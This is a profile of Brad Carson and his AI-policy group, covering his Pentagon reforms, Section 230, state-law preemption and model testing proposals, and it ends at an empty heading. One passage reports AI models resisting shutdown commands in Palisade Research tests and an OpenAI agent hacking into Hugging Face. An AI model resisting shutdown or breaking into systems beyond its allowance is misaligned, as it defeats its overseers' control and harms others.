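# Brad Carson, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Case for AI Safeguards

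## Carson's career and the founding of Americans for Responsible Innovation

Brad Carson is an American lawyer, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma and the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that lobbies for rules on artificial intelligence. He founded ARI in late 2023 with Eric Gastfriend, who had earlier started a health technology company. Carson was then running the University of Tulsa, which he left in May 2025 to work on AI full time. ARI presses lawmakers to guard against the harms AI already causes and those that more powerful systems might cause. Much of its advocacy concerns frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Carson has also campaigned against preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws.

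Carson's early career had little to do with technology. Roll Call's *Brad Carson’s latest role puts him in the fight over AI*, an interview from early 2026, reports that he won Oklahoma's second congressional district, in the east of the state, as a moderate Democrat with just under 55 percent of the vote, and held it two years later with 74 percent. He served from 2001 to 2005. In 2004 he gave up the seat to run for the Senate and lost to the Republican Tom Coburn with 41 percent of the vote, seven points more than John Kerry won in Oklahoma in that year's presidential election. Carson then wrote an essay for *The New Republic* arguing that the culture war was real and that it was a conflict over "modernity itself". He told Roll Call that no Democrat could win his old district today without about ten years of rebuilding. That view gives him, as a lobbyist, a practical reason to court Republicans,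 and may be part of why ARI calls itself bipartisan.

In Congress, Carson voted to authorise the invasion of Iraq. He went there in 2008 as a Navy intelligence officer, leading teams that examined blast sites and weapons caches alongside an Army bomb-disposal battalion. He earned a Bronze Star for the tour, which he calls his favourite job. President Obama later brought him into the Pentagon as general counsel of the Army in 2012 and under secretary of the Army in 2014. From April 2015 he was acting under secretary of defense for personnel and readiness, in charge of personnel policy for all the armed forces. The public record of how he goes about changing a large institution is fullest for his year in that post.

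### Force of the Future

Ash Carter, the defence secretary, began a review of military careers in February 2015, and Carson took it over that spring. Military Times (2016) reported that Carter feared rigid career tracks were putting off young people with scarce skills, such as cyber warfare. Much of the rigidity came from the Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980, which governs the "up or out" promotion system.

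Under that system, boards consider officers for promotion by year group at set points in their service. In a speech that Federal News Network's *Outgoing DoD personnel chief says reforms were inevitable, more to come* covered in April 2016, Carson put those points at twelve years for major and sixteen for lieutenant colonel. An officer who is passed over once is in trouble, and one who is passed over twice has to leave. So an officer who spends two years on a degree comes up for promotion at the same time as colleagues who spent those years in the expected posts, and has less to show. In the Department of Defense's *Remarks on "The Next Two Links to the Force of the Future"*, from June 2016, Carter cited Joseph Riley, the country's top officer cadet of 2013. The Army nearly forced Riley out because he had taken up a Rhodes scholarship at Oxford, and he stayed only because General Milley intervened.

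Carson told senators that the working groups had produced more than 120 position papers. In *You Don’t Get to the NDAA Personnel Reforms*, Carson (2018) later described staff sleeping in their offices as they wrote proposals over four months. The plan would have based promotion more on experience and less on time served, and let some people leave the up-or-out track to become permanent specialists. It would also have sent more personnel to civilian graduate schools and on tours in industry, and lengthened leave for new parents. Another idea was lateral entry, which would let mid-career civilians, such as experts in network defence, join at a rank that matched their experience.

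Carter's first announcement, in November 2015, included almost none of the larger ideas. Garamone (2015), in *Carter Details Force of the Future Initiatives*, reported more modest measures: a Defense Digital Service that would hire technologists for short stints, twice as many fellowships in private companies, and a wider trial of software that matched people to postings. The second package, in January 2016, concerned families. Carter set maternity leave at twelve weeks across the services, lengthened childcare hours on bases, and promised to pay for troops to freeze their eggs or sperm. Carson told Pellerin, a Pentagon reporter, in *Force of the Future Reforms Move Forward* that the department could order the maternity leave itself but had to ask Congress for longer paternity leave.

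The officer reforms came last, in June 2016, after Carson had gone. They needed a change in the law, and Carter asked Congress for four things:

- Officers whom a board has already selected wait for a vacancy in order of seniority, by what the services call lineal numbers. The services would be able to move the best performers up the queue.
- Officers who were studying or trying an unusual post could put off their promotion board until they had caught up.
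- Lateral entry, which already existed for doctors, would extend to specialists in fields such as cyber security.
- Future defence secretaries could let the services waive parts of the 1980 law to build up a critical skill quickly.

Carter added that the up-or-out system "isn't broken". In 2014, Carson had told an Army audience that the system was antiquated and harmed readiness, and he recalled that the crowd gasped.

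Analysts disagree about why the bigger plan shrank. *The "Force of the Future"*, published in November 2015 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave two explanations. Todd Harrison blamed senior officers, who had risen through the existing system and had trouble seeing its faults. Mark Cancian thought the reformers had failed to make their case because they had plenty of stories about good people leaving but no data showing that those who left were better than those who stayed. The plan was also expensive, at over $1 billion a year by press estimates. Cancian calculated that if 5 percent of service members took 18 weeks of paternity leave, the forces would lose the equivalent of 24,000 people.

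Researchers at RAND, a policy institute that does much work for the Pentagon, later examined the question. *Muddling Through* (Robbert, Lee and colleagues, 2021) concluded that cultural bias was not the main reason for the poor reception. Armed forces cannot properly test a new personnel system short of war, so they prefer small changes whose effects they can measure against the status quo. This explanation is closer to Cancian's view than to Harrison's. But the finding rests partly on discussions with the services' own staff, who would naturally describe their resistance as prudence, and the same researchers called culture the most prominent constraint on officer reform in general.

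Carson also had a legal problem. In July 2015 Obama nominated him as permanent under secretary while he was already acting under secretary. In August a federal appeals court ruled that nobody could be both the nominee and the acting official. John McCain, the Republican who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, complained to the president in November, and Carson gave up the acting title and became acting principal deputy, with much the same powers. According to Defense One's *Why Is The Pentagon’s Personnel-Reform Chief Stepping Down?* (2016), the leader of such a reform should by then have been visiting Capitol Hill regularly, but Carson largely stayed away because McCain did not want to hear that he was still leading it.

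Carson's nomination came before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 25 February 2016, and the committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nominations* (2016) records the session in full. McCain called the initiative "an outrageous waste of official time and resources". He asked why the Pentagon wanted costly new benefits to retain people while it was pushing out 3,000 Army captains who wished to stay. He also accused Carson of briefing unions, think tanks and the press but never the committee. Carson answered that he had met committee staff the previous August and had never refused a request. McCain's staff said that meeting had been about Carson's confirmation. Jim Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who had backed Carson's earlier nominations, then raised whistleblower complaints of a hostile work environment in Carson's office. Inhofe said he could not tell whether they had merit, and asked for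 a delay while the Pentagon assessed the office. Carson denied the allegation and accepted the assessment.

Senators also doubted that the uniformed services had been given a real say. Carson insisted they had taken part from the first day, in meetings that ran to six hours a week. Two years later he wrote that no senior leader at the department, military or civilian, had shared his belief that the system needed an overhaul. Both statements can be true, since officers could have attended the meetings and still disliked the plan, but the later one partly explains what the senators had been hearing.

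Carson resigned on 14 March, effective 8 April. In an email to his staff, he cited the work already done, the "low likelihood of confirmation" and the short time the administration had left.

Congress was more receptive to his ideas than it had been to him. Within months the Senate passed a defence bill with at least 17 sections that advanced Force of the Future proposals, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Despite Hostile Reception, Force of the Future Survives in Defense Bill*. The House version included less of the plan. McCain himself now publicly questioned whether the forces kept good people in spite of their personnel system. The larger changes to officer careers came in the defence act that President Trump signed in August 2018. It loosened the up-or-out promotion rules and let the services create alternative career paths, according to Military Times (2018).

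It is hard to determine how much credit Carson deserves for the 2018 reforms. When three analysts from the Bipartisan Policy Center called Force of the Future a failure, he replied that the reforms would never have happened without it. He credited the ideas to others, chiefly the economists David Lyle and Tim Kane, and credited his own team with the bureaucratic fight that made it possible to discuss the subject. The eventual law overlaps with Carter's requests, and the 2016 Senate bill took up the ideas while the argument was still fresh. This is decent evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that Congress would otherwise have done nothing. Robbert and colleagues add a less flattering explanation for the success, which is that the services accepted the 2018 measures because they were small and built on what already existed.

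Opinions of his tenure differ. The military historian Richard Kohn has called Carson the most successful and consequential person ever to hold the job, according to *Brad Carson*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's biography of its president. A person interviewed by POGO, a government watchdog, thought many of the reforms were more like bribes to keep people in the military, and that the effort had lacked champions in Congress and the backing of a high-ranking general. Carson concluded that anyone who pushes a major change through a big bureaucracy will become a target for criticism.

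### Tulsa and the case for philosophy

Carson taught at the University of Virginia for some years before becoming president of the University of Tulsa in July 2021. The university had recently eliminated dozens of programmes in a contested restructuring, according to NonDoc, an Oklahoma news site. Carson brought back undergraduate degrees in philosophy, religion and music and opened an Honors College built around the great books.

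He now defends those choices by pointing to AI. He told Roll Call that machines will soon displace the work people do for a living, and that over the next 20 to 50 years most people will face older questions, such as what a good life is and what it means to be human. He admits that this view is "a bit unfashionable". The forecast is sweeping, but it explains why, as a university president who expected AI to change the value of a degree, he put money into philosophy.

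Running a university also left Carson worried about what he calls cognitive off-loading, the habit of handing one's thinking to a machine. He describes himself as a "super user" of language models for research and coding, but he worries about students who let the model do the work. He argues that this and other present harms, including algorithmic bias and dangers to children, weaken democracy and people's ability to think clearly about the future. Weakened institutions, in his view, will be less able to counter misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The argument assumes that reliance on AI weakens judgement widely enough to affect public life, and that public institutions are what keep a dangerous system in check. Carson asserted both in the interview without offering evidence for either.

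When Carson announced his departure from the University of Tulsa in May 2025, the university said he was leaving because he believed AI was "the most important issue confronting the world today" and wanted to help shape how societies govern it.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) dates its founding to late 2023 in *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Other accounts say 2024, apparently because its founders, Carson and Gastfriend, made the group public on 6 March 2024 in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Financial data from Cause IQ, a database of nonprofits, favours the earlier date, since ARI took in about $500,000 in 2023, before it had any employees.

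ARI's stated mission is to help policymakers build a framework that protects the public from harm while fostering innovation. Carson and Gastfriend divided the work into three areas: current harms, such as algorithmic bias and election interference; national security, including export controls; and emerging risks. The group's principles include maintaining America's lead and keeping industry from capturing its regulators. ARI says it takes no money from for-profit companies. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director, while Doug Calidas, the senior vice president of government affairs, leads policy development and outreach to policymakers, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

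ARI is a 501(c)(4) organisation, a type of nonprofit that may lobby and engage in politics but whose donors get no tax deduction. Carson also leads a sister body, the Center for Responsible Innovation (CRI). CRI's *Informing the Conversation on AI Policy* explains that it is a 501(c)(3), a type of nonprofit whose donors may deduct their gifts but which faces tax-law limits on lobbying. CRI does research and runs educational programmes, while ARI does the advocacy, although Roll Call mistakenly called CRI the "advocacy affiliate". The two are separate legal entities that may share resources under a formal agreement, but each spends its donations only on its own activities.

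Carson says he learned in the House that members of Congress have too much to do. He sees them as "overwhelmed by the sheer number of issues", obliged to get every question right but unable to be expert in all of them. He therefore puts much of his effort into their staff, who tend to use language models themselves and understand how they can be used for good and bad ends. Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024) reported that ARI initially proposed adapting rules that already worked in financial services, cybersecurity and nuclear energy. This suited busy legislators, who would not have to start from nothing. Carson traces his approach to his time as a member, but it could also be an attempt to correct his mistake in 2016, when he lost the Senate committee's support partly by keeping his distance from it.

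ARI has since widened its audience beyond Washington. Giovanni Rocco announced the group's advocacy programme in all 50 states, with a dozen new staff. Carson said at the time that the states could no longer be "a secondary front", because the industry was already investing there.

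## Liability and state AI laws

Carson bases his defence of state AI laws on the history of Section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He made this case most fully at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 18 March 2026, held to mark the law's thirtieth anniversary. In his written statement, *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026), he argued that Congress was about to repeat with AI the mistake it had made with the internet.

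### Section 230 and the courts

Before Section 230, American law treated publishers and distributors differently. A publisher, such as a newspaper, chooses what to print and is fully liable for it. A distributor, such as a bookshop, is liable only if it knows that a particular item is unlawful and keeps supplying it. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy, an online service, was a publisher because it moderated its message boards. The ruling penalised companies for trying to clean up their sites, since a service that removed nothing ran less risk.

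Congress responded with two protections. Subsection (c)(2) lets platforms take down material in good faith without becoming liable, which Carson considers a reasonable correction. Under the broader subsection (c)(1), a platform is not treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read those words as protecting distributors too, so a platform could ignore a warning about a specific harmful post and still be immune. Carson told the committee that later courts stretched the immunity to cover recommendation algorithms and product design.

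He offered two accounts of what went wrong. The first is that Congress should never have passed (c)(1), because judges could have worked out the rules case by case as harms came up. The second is that the statute was sound and the court in *Zeran* misread it. He didn't choose between them in writing, but when Senator Capito questioned him, he said that he thought, "more than most on the panel," that Section 230 was a mistake, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026) of the hearing.

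Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer who now works on platform regulation at Stanford, defended Section 230. Without it, she said, platforms that moderated at all would delete anything remotely risky, and only the giants could afford the years of litigation. She mentioned a YouTube rival that won its lawsuit but went bankrupt in the process. Carson does not weigh these risks in his statement. But Keller did not ask Congress to extend the immunity to AI. She said that whatever falls outside Section 230 comes under ordinary tort law, the largely court-made law under which people sue for harm, which offers more flexible tools.

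### From platforms to AI

Carson argues that Section 230 does not cover what a chatbot writes. The law protects a host from liability for somebody else's content. A chatbot's user supplies the prompt, but the company chose the training data, fine-tuned the model and set the parameters under which it runs, so the answer is largely the company's own work. Carson accepts that if a user makes an image with AI and posts it on Facebook, Facebook is still only a host. Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute, who wants to keep Section 230, agreed that it does not cover an AI company's own output. Carson still wants Congress to pass a bill from Senators Hawley and Durbin that would make this explicit, because he concluded from *Zeran* that a judge under pressure to settle a new kind of case may not follow a law's plain text.

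He was less consistent about whether a model's output is speech. He told one senator that what ChatGPT writes for a user is the company's "own speech", and told others that AI output is not speech that the First Amendment protects. Section 230 does not protect the company under either view, but if the output is the company's own speech, the company can use the First Amendment as a defense instead. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing technology companies, told the committee that AI output counts as speech in some cases and not in others.

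Carson then argues that Congress should not give broad immunity to an industry whose future it cannot predict. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, only 7 percent of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist. Carson contends that Section 230 then kept courts from building up rules on platform liability, and that Congress could not assemble a majority to change the statute. There is good evidence for the claim about Congress. Nearly eight years had passed since it last amended Section 230, and Lima-Strong found little sign that the senators agreed on what to do next.

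The courts have been more active than Carson acknowledges. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, an appeals court let bereaved parents sue over a Snapchat filter that encouraged fast driving, because their complaint was about the company's design, not a user's post. Bergman had just taken a case about addictive design to a jury in Los Angeles. Keller said that judges were working out which features, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, count as design. These changes took decades, and many families lost their cases, so Carson is right about the delay, but "frozen in place" is too strong.

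Carson applies this lesson to preemption. He calls Section 230 a "meta-law", a law that settles who will govern an industry before anyone has decided how. He argues that the first such law is often the last major one because it gives the winners the power to resist later corrections. In his account, a federal law that blocked state AI rules without replacing them would be another meta-law. He believes it would strip states of the power to apply their tort and consumer law to AI, and that the preemption proposals in Congress up to then were really grants of immunity.

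Carson would accept preemption at a price. He told the committee that a federal framework could include three things:

- Agencies would set liability standards for different categories of risk and revise them as the technology changed.
- The government would encourage a market in independent audits and safety certificates, by favouring certified products in its own purchasing and by offering safe harbours, which protect a company from liability if it meets set conditions.
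- Developers would have to carry liability insurance in proportion to the capability and risk of their systems. The insurance would compensate victims, and premiums would give companies a reason to be careful.

Carson did not say which agencies would do this or how much cover a developer would need. Insurers price risk from past claims, and there are few for the most capable models. Carson answers that pricing would improve with experience, which is more plausible for frequent, modest harms than for a rare catastrophe. Audits raise practical problems too. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) covers a panel held in Washington on 1 December 2026. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said there that lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative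 from Utah, wondered how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

### A teenager and a chatbot

Suppose a fifteen-year-old talks to a chatbot about suicide for months, the chatbot encourages him, and he harms himself. His parents want compensation, and their state has a law that requires companies to test how chatbots handle such conversations before offering them to minors.

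Under current law, the parents can sue in tort, arguing that the company designed the product badly or carelessly. They must prove that the design was at fault and caused the harm, and the company will probably invoke the First Amendment. Bergman told senators that his firm had brought the first such case, over a 14-year-old boy who took his own life, and had overcome a First Amendment challenge. Meanwhile, the state can enforce its testing law.

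If a court read Section 230 broadly, the company could argue that its model only rearranged what other people had written, or that the boy's own prompts produced the replies. The suit might then end before the parents saw any of the company's internal documents. Something similar happened to another of Bergman's clients, a 12-year-old girl whom Snapchat's friend recommendations connected to a man who raped her. Bergman told the committee that the judge found the result offensive to the conscience but dismissed the case.

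If preemption without federal rules worked as Carson described, it would block the parents' lawsuit as well as the testing law. If the statute preserved general tort law, however, the parents could still sue, and only the testing law would be preempted. The state could then act against the company after a child was harmed, but it could not require the test that might have prevented the harm.

Under Carson's framework, the parents would sue under a standard that an agency had set for chatbots that talk to minors. Insurance would pay them even if the developer was small and short of money. But if the developer had passed an independent audit, the safe harbour might reduce or remove its liability, and Carson has not said which. A generous safe harbour could leave these parents worse off than they are now.

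### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of preemption worry most about the cost of complying with many different laws. According to Keith, Schruers pointed to online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. States may also define AI products differently. Schruers expects smaller businesses to suffer most, and some to withdraw from states where compliance is too hard. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly predicted in *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the growing patchwork of laws would "significantly burden smaller application providers". In earlier House testimony at the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Thierer quoted Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who warned that his state's AI law would "create a complex compliance regime" for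 developers and deployers.

Others argue that AI development is interstate by nature. A company can sell different cars in different states, but it cannot easily train a different model for each. According to an essay in Lawfare, one state's training rules would in effect bind the whole country if the labs complied, as they probably would for a market the size of California. Voters in Ohio would then live under rules made by legislators they never elected. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology trade group, adds that state officials lack the expertise and national security knowledge to set safety standards for frontier models, though she would leave the states a role in consumer protection.

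Carson answered the cost argument in *A New Section 230*, a September 2025 op-ed. The frontier labs complaining about a patchwork of state laws are among the best-funded companies in the world, he wrote, and a single rulebook makes sense only if it contains real rules. That is a fair reply to OpenAI or Google, but it does not help a ten-person company that builds an application on somebody else's model, the case Thierer has in mind. Legislators could exempt small firms or give them lighter duties, but the states' definitions would still conflict.

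In the same op-ed, Carson praised lawmakers "from Tennessee to California" for protecting artists, voters and young people online. He mentioned subjects such as deepfakes and cloned voices in elections but named no statutes. He also cited a poll by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 73 percent of Americans said AI companies should be liable for harm their technology causes. He wrote that a genuine national framework would impose enforceable duties of care, require companies to assess risks and report incidents, keep dangerous systems offline, and leave consumer protection and child welfare to the states.

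Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, takes a position between the two camps. In *AI Federalism* (2025), he agreed that frontier development is largely interstate commerce, which Congress would ideally regulate. But he called the fear of state overregulation speculative, because the state laws then in force placed no significant burden on developers. He also looked at how federal and state governments had divided authority over earlier technologies. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, after decades of experience with air travel, it barred states from regulating "rates, routes, or services" but left alone their laws on airport zoning and on airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Bullock concluded that Congress should preempt narrow, well-understood categories of state law, and only to the extent that it has its own rules to replace them.

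This comes close to Carson's condition for accepting preemption, and many supporters of preemption now accept the principle. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described the new consensus in *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) as "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". The remaining dispute is over how demanding the federal rules must be and which state laws would survive them.

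### The preemption bills and the charge of immunity

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium, which the House passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. According to Bullock, it would have stopped states from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI, although lawyers disputed its scope. Later drafts cut the term to five years, tied it to federal broadband money and exempted "generally applicable" laws, meaning those that treat AI like any other technology. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

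Republican leaders tried again in November with the annual defence bill, but that attempt also failed. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) dates the first reports of the attempt to 17 November and President Trump's public support to the next day.

Roll Call reported that ARI lobbied Congress against preemption, but ARI's share of the credit is hard to establish, and one small nonprofit did not decide a 99 to 1 vote. Carson himself attributed both defeats of preemption to a backlash from child-safety advocates, artists and state lawmakers, and ARI is best seen as one member of that coalition.

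Carson's charge that these proposals amounted to immunity fits the early House text better than the version the Senate rejected. Negligence and product liability law applies to chatbots as it does to cars, so an exemption for generally applicable laws should have preserved it. A separate and serious objection is that the moratorium would still have overridden laws written specifically for AI without replacing them.

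The White House published its own plan, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two days after Carson testified. Under the plan, Congress would set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and override state laws that imposed undue burdens. States could still enforce general laws against AI developers, "including particular laws to protect children, prevent fraud, and protect consumers", but they could not regulate AI development or penalise a developer when a third party used its model to break the law.

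That last restriction is the closest provision to Section 230 in any of these texts. It would not help the company in the teenager's case, since the chatbot itself caused the harm. It could help a company whose model a fraudster used to clone a voice, even if the company knew about the problem and did nothing, which is close to the result in *Zeran*. In the plan's section on children, the White House also warned Congress against "open-ended liability". The White House thus supports partial immunity and is reluctant to create new duties, but under its plan people injured by a product could still sue.

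Carson made a better argument against it in a second op-ed, *How the AI Framework Breaks Trump's Promise to Kids, Artists and Communities* (3 April 2026). He wrote that general laws mostly apply after the damage is done. A state could punish people who shared images of child abuse but could not check whether a company had trained its model on such images. He compared this to letting families sue an airline after a crash while forbidding anyone to test the plane. The comparison holds as long as no federal body does the testing, and the White House had proposed no federal testing requirement to replace state ones.

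He also read the exception for children as covering only laws that do not mention AI. The wording is ambiguous, because "particular laws to protect children" could include a chatbot law. Leaked accounts cited by the Consumer Federation of America (2026) support his reading. They describe David Sacks, a White House adviser, calling lawmakers in Utah and Florida to stop bills on children's safety and AI.

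The op-ed is weaker on copyright. Carson objected that the White House would let judges decide whether companies may train models on copyrighted work, since artists cannot match the companies' legal budgets. But his case against Section 230 relies on the courts to make good law through private lawsuits, and the parents of an injured child cannot match those budgets either. Compulsory insurance would guarantee money to pay them if they won, but they might still be unable to afford to sue.

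Not every supporter of a single rulebook wants to limit liability. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, said her draft bill would create one national standard and a duty of care to protect children. Carson had complained that the White House plan lacked such a duty.

### The executive order and the new Congress

After the failures in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. Carson has campaigned against the order.

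Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a milder law based on giving people notice. Supporters of preemption can take this as proof that the original was too burdensome, but it also shows that a state can rewrite its own AI law within two years of passing it. In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power.

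Minnesota has kept its ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people, which took effect on 1 August with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on free speech grounds, and the Justice Department backed the company, according to Constantin (2026) in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The ruling, which xAI has appealed, therefore leaves open whether AI output is protected speech, a question on which much of Carson's liability argument depends.

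The main proposal in Congress is now the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with Democratic and Republican cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require the largest developers to manage catastrophic risks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, states could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for businesses that use AI.

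The charge of immunity hardly applies to this bill, because the teenager's parents could still sue and the state could probably keep its testing law as a protection for minors. The bill includes the audits Carson asked for, but its sponsors' summary doesn't list compulsory insurance or liability standards set by an agency. Fiefia objects that the preemption would last three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI".

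Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, proposed turning its preemption clause into a floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. The change would satisfy most of Carson's objections but deny the industry much of what it wants from a single rulebook, because companies would still have to follow the strictest state's rules. Someone would also have to decide which state laws count as more protective.

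The president could also veto any bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, expects this threat to push Democrats towards lighter rules. Thierer doubts they will pass a comprehensive law at all, and thinks they will prefer investigations to working with the White House. As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts state AI laws in general, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce a Utah bill he withdrew earlier in the year. The bill would make AI companies publish their safety protocols.

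## AI risk, military use and chip exports to China

Carson fears the harm AI already does, above all to children, and the harm more capable systems might do later. In Coruzant Technologies' *Brad Carson Podcast Transcript*, he said labs should test whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, coach a child into self-harm or help terrorists make biological or chemical weapons. He mentioned five lawsuits in which families blame ChatGPT for a child's suicide. He told Roll Call that he also worries about weak human oversight, misaligned AI and loss of control, where people could no longer correct a system or switch it off.

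### Present harms and later dangers

Some of the evidence on loss of control comes from tests by Palisade Research, publicised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in which AI models in some cases resisted shutdown commands 97 percent of the time. There was also an incident outside the laboratory in the summer of 2026, when an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, hacked into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Carson and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, asked President Trump to open an investigation with independent auditors, according to ARI's *In the News* (2026). The break-in is evidence that agents can do damage, but it is far less serious than a system that nobody can switch off.

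Carson is less sure than many people in the field what it would mean to align AI with human values. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI* (2025), a talk to a conference of technical researchers, he said he leaned towards the view of the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who doubts that any moral principle holds in every situation. If Dancy is right, developers cannot simply write down the correct values and train a model to follow them. Misaligned AI is still a worry, because an agent that breaks into a website against its developer's wishes is misaligned under any view of ethics.

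In the 2025 talk, Carson also expanded on his argument that present harms weaken the institutions needed to control misaligned AI. People encounter recommender systems, which choose what they see online, at least 50 to 80 times a day. Other systems predict who will repay a loan, commit another crime or abuse a child, and Carson cited sceptics at Princeton who think these systems are barely better than human judgement or chance. He believes that recommenders confine people to opinions they already hold, and that as democracy weakens, it becomes harder to pass rules for the most capable models.

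To support this, Carson would need to show that people or agencies who rely heavily on AI come to make worse decisions than similar ones who don't, and that this decline makes legislatures less able to pass and enforce rules on technology. The second is harder to show, and his own examples suggest another explanation, which is that lobbying money could stop a bill even if every voter were thinking clearly. In the same talk he said that 70 to 90 percent of Americans are sceptical of AI and want heavy regulation, so voters can evidently still see a risk. In The Chuck Toddcast's *AI Needs Serious Regulation & Serious Regulators* (2026), an interview with the journalist Chuck Todd, he blamed congressional leaders for holding up a popular bill on children's online safety after calls from companies such as Meta.

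He has better evidence for a related fear, that democracy may not survive the loss of meaningful work. Light manufacturing left his old congressional district for Mexico and then Asia, and he described the opiate and methamphetamine addiction that followed. He also cited the sociologist William Julius Wilson, who studied American inner cities after their factories closed. These cases show what happens to a place when its jobs go, but Carson takes the idea that AI will remove most jobs largely from the labs' own stated ambitions.

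### Testing and release

In March 2026, Carson told Todd that the frontier labs xAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI should have to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as creating new pathogens or helping with cyberattacks, and report the results to the government. He suggested the Commerce Department, which handles export controls, or the Energy Department, which looks after nuclear weapons. Under his proposal, if tests proved that a model could develop a novel pathogen for use as a weapon, the law would forbid the model's release.

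His earlier academic work gives some reason to doubt how often terrorists would use such a model. Carson taught a course on terrorism at the University of Virginia and used to ask his students why terrorists prefer explosives and guns to germs. His answer is that biological and chemical weapons are difficult and achieve too little for the money. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with a billion dollars and highly trained recruits, killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $500,000 to carry out. But part of that argument depends on the difficulty, which a capable model might reduce, so terrorists' past preferences are much less reassuring about what they could do with expert help.

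The rule also needs a clearer threshold. Carson told Todd that most leading models already outperform virologists with PhDs. If that level of skill were enough to block a release, the government would have to block most of them, including models that help people develop vaccines. He presumably means models that would still give dangerous help with safeguards in place, since he asked for safeguards in the same answer.

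ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) recommended that the government review developers instead of single models, because a system's abilities now depend on the model, the computing power behind it and its "scaffolding", the software that lets it use tools and work in steps. A model that passes a pre-release test in March could become more dangerous by September if somebody builds better tools for it.

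The most serious objection to the veto is that a government could use it to punish a company it dislikes. Events in 2026 made this a practical concern. In the online summary of *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, ARI complained that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". On 12 June, according to Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, the government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's model Fable 5 while the company was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's plan for a federal law, published ten days earlier, avoids the problem because its evaluator could not block a release, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out. But this also means the evaluator could not stop a dangerous model. Since the administration already blocks models without a statute, a law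 with written criteria might restrain it more than the present arrangement does.

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a lab to test a model for these dangers before releasing it. Labs may submit models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body with a budget of $15 million, and may stop at any time. An executive order from June asks developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Three states have passed laws on frontier AI safety. Carson told Todd that the reporting rules in California and New York were a good step but not enough.

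ARI published a fuller federal plan in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) covers only a handful of rich developers and would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. It would give the government regular, confidential information about how far the labs had automated their own research, which Carson's rule for Todd did not cover. States could still demand more than the federal minimum. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would let private auditors gradually take over checking models, but only with government approval, and the government could still step in when they failed. This gives the state a bigger role than Carson described to the Senate in March, when he put more weight on insurance and private certificates.

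Each of these plans needs officials who understand the models. Carson told Coruzant that the government must be able to hire some of the world's best engineers and pay them "accordingly", which was also the aim of Force of the Future.

### AI in the military

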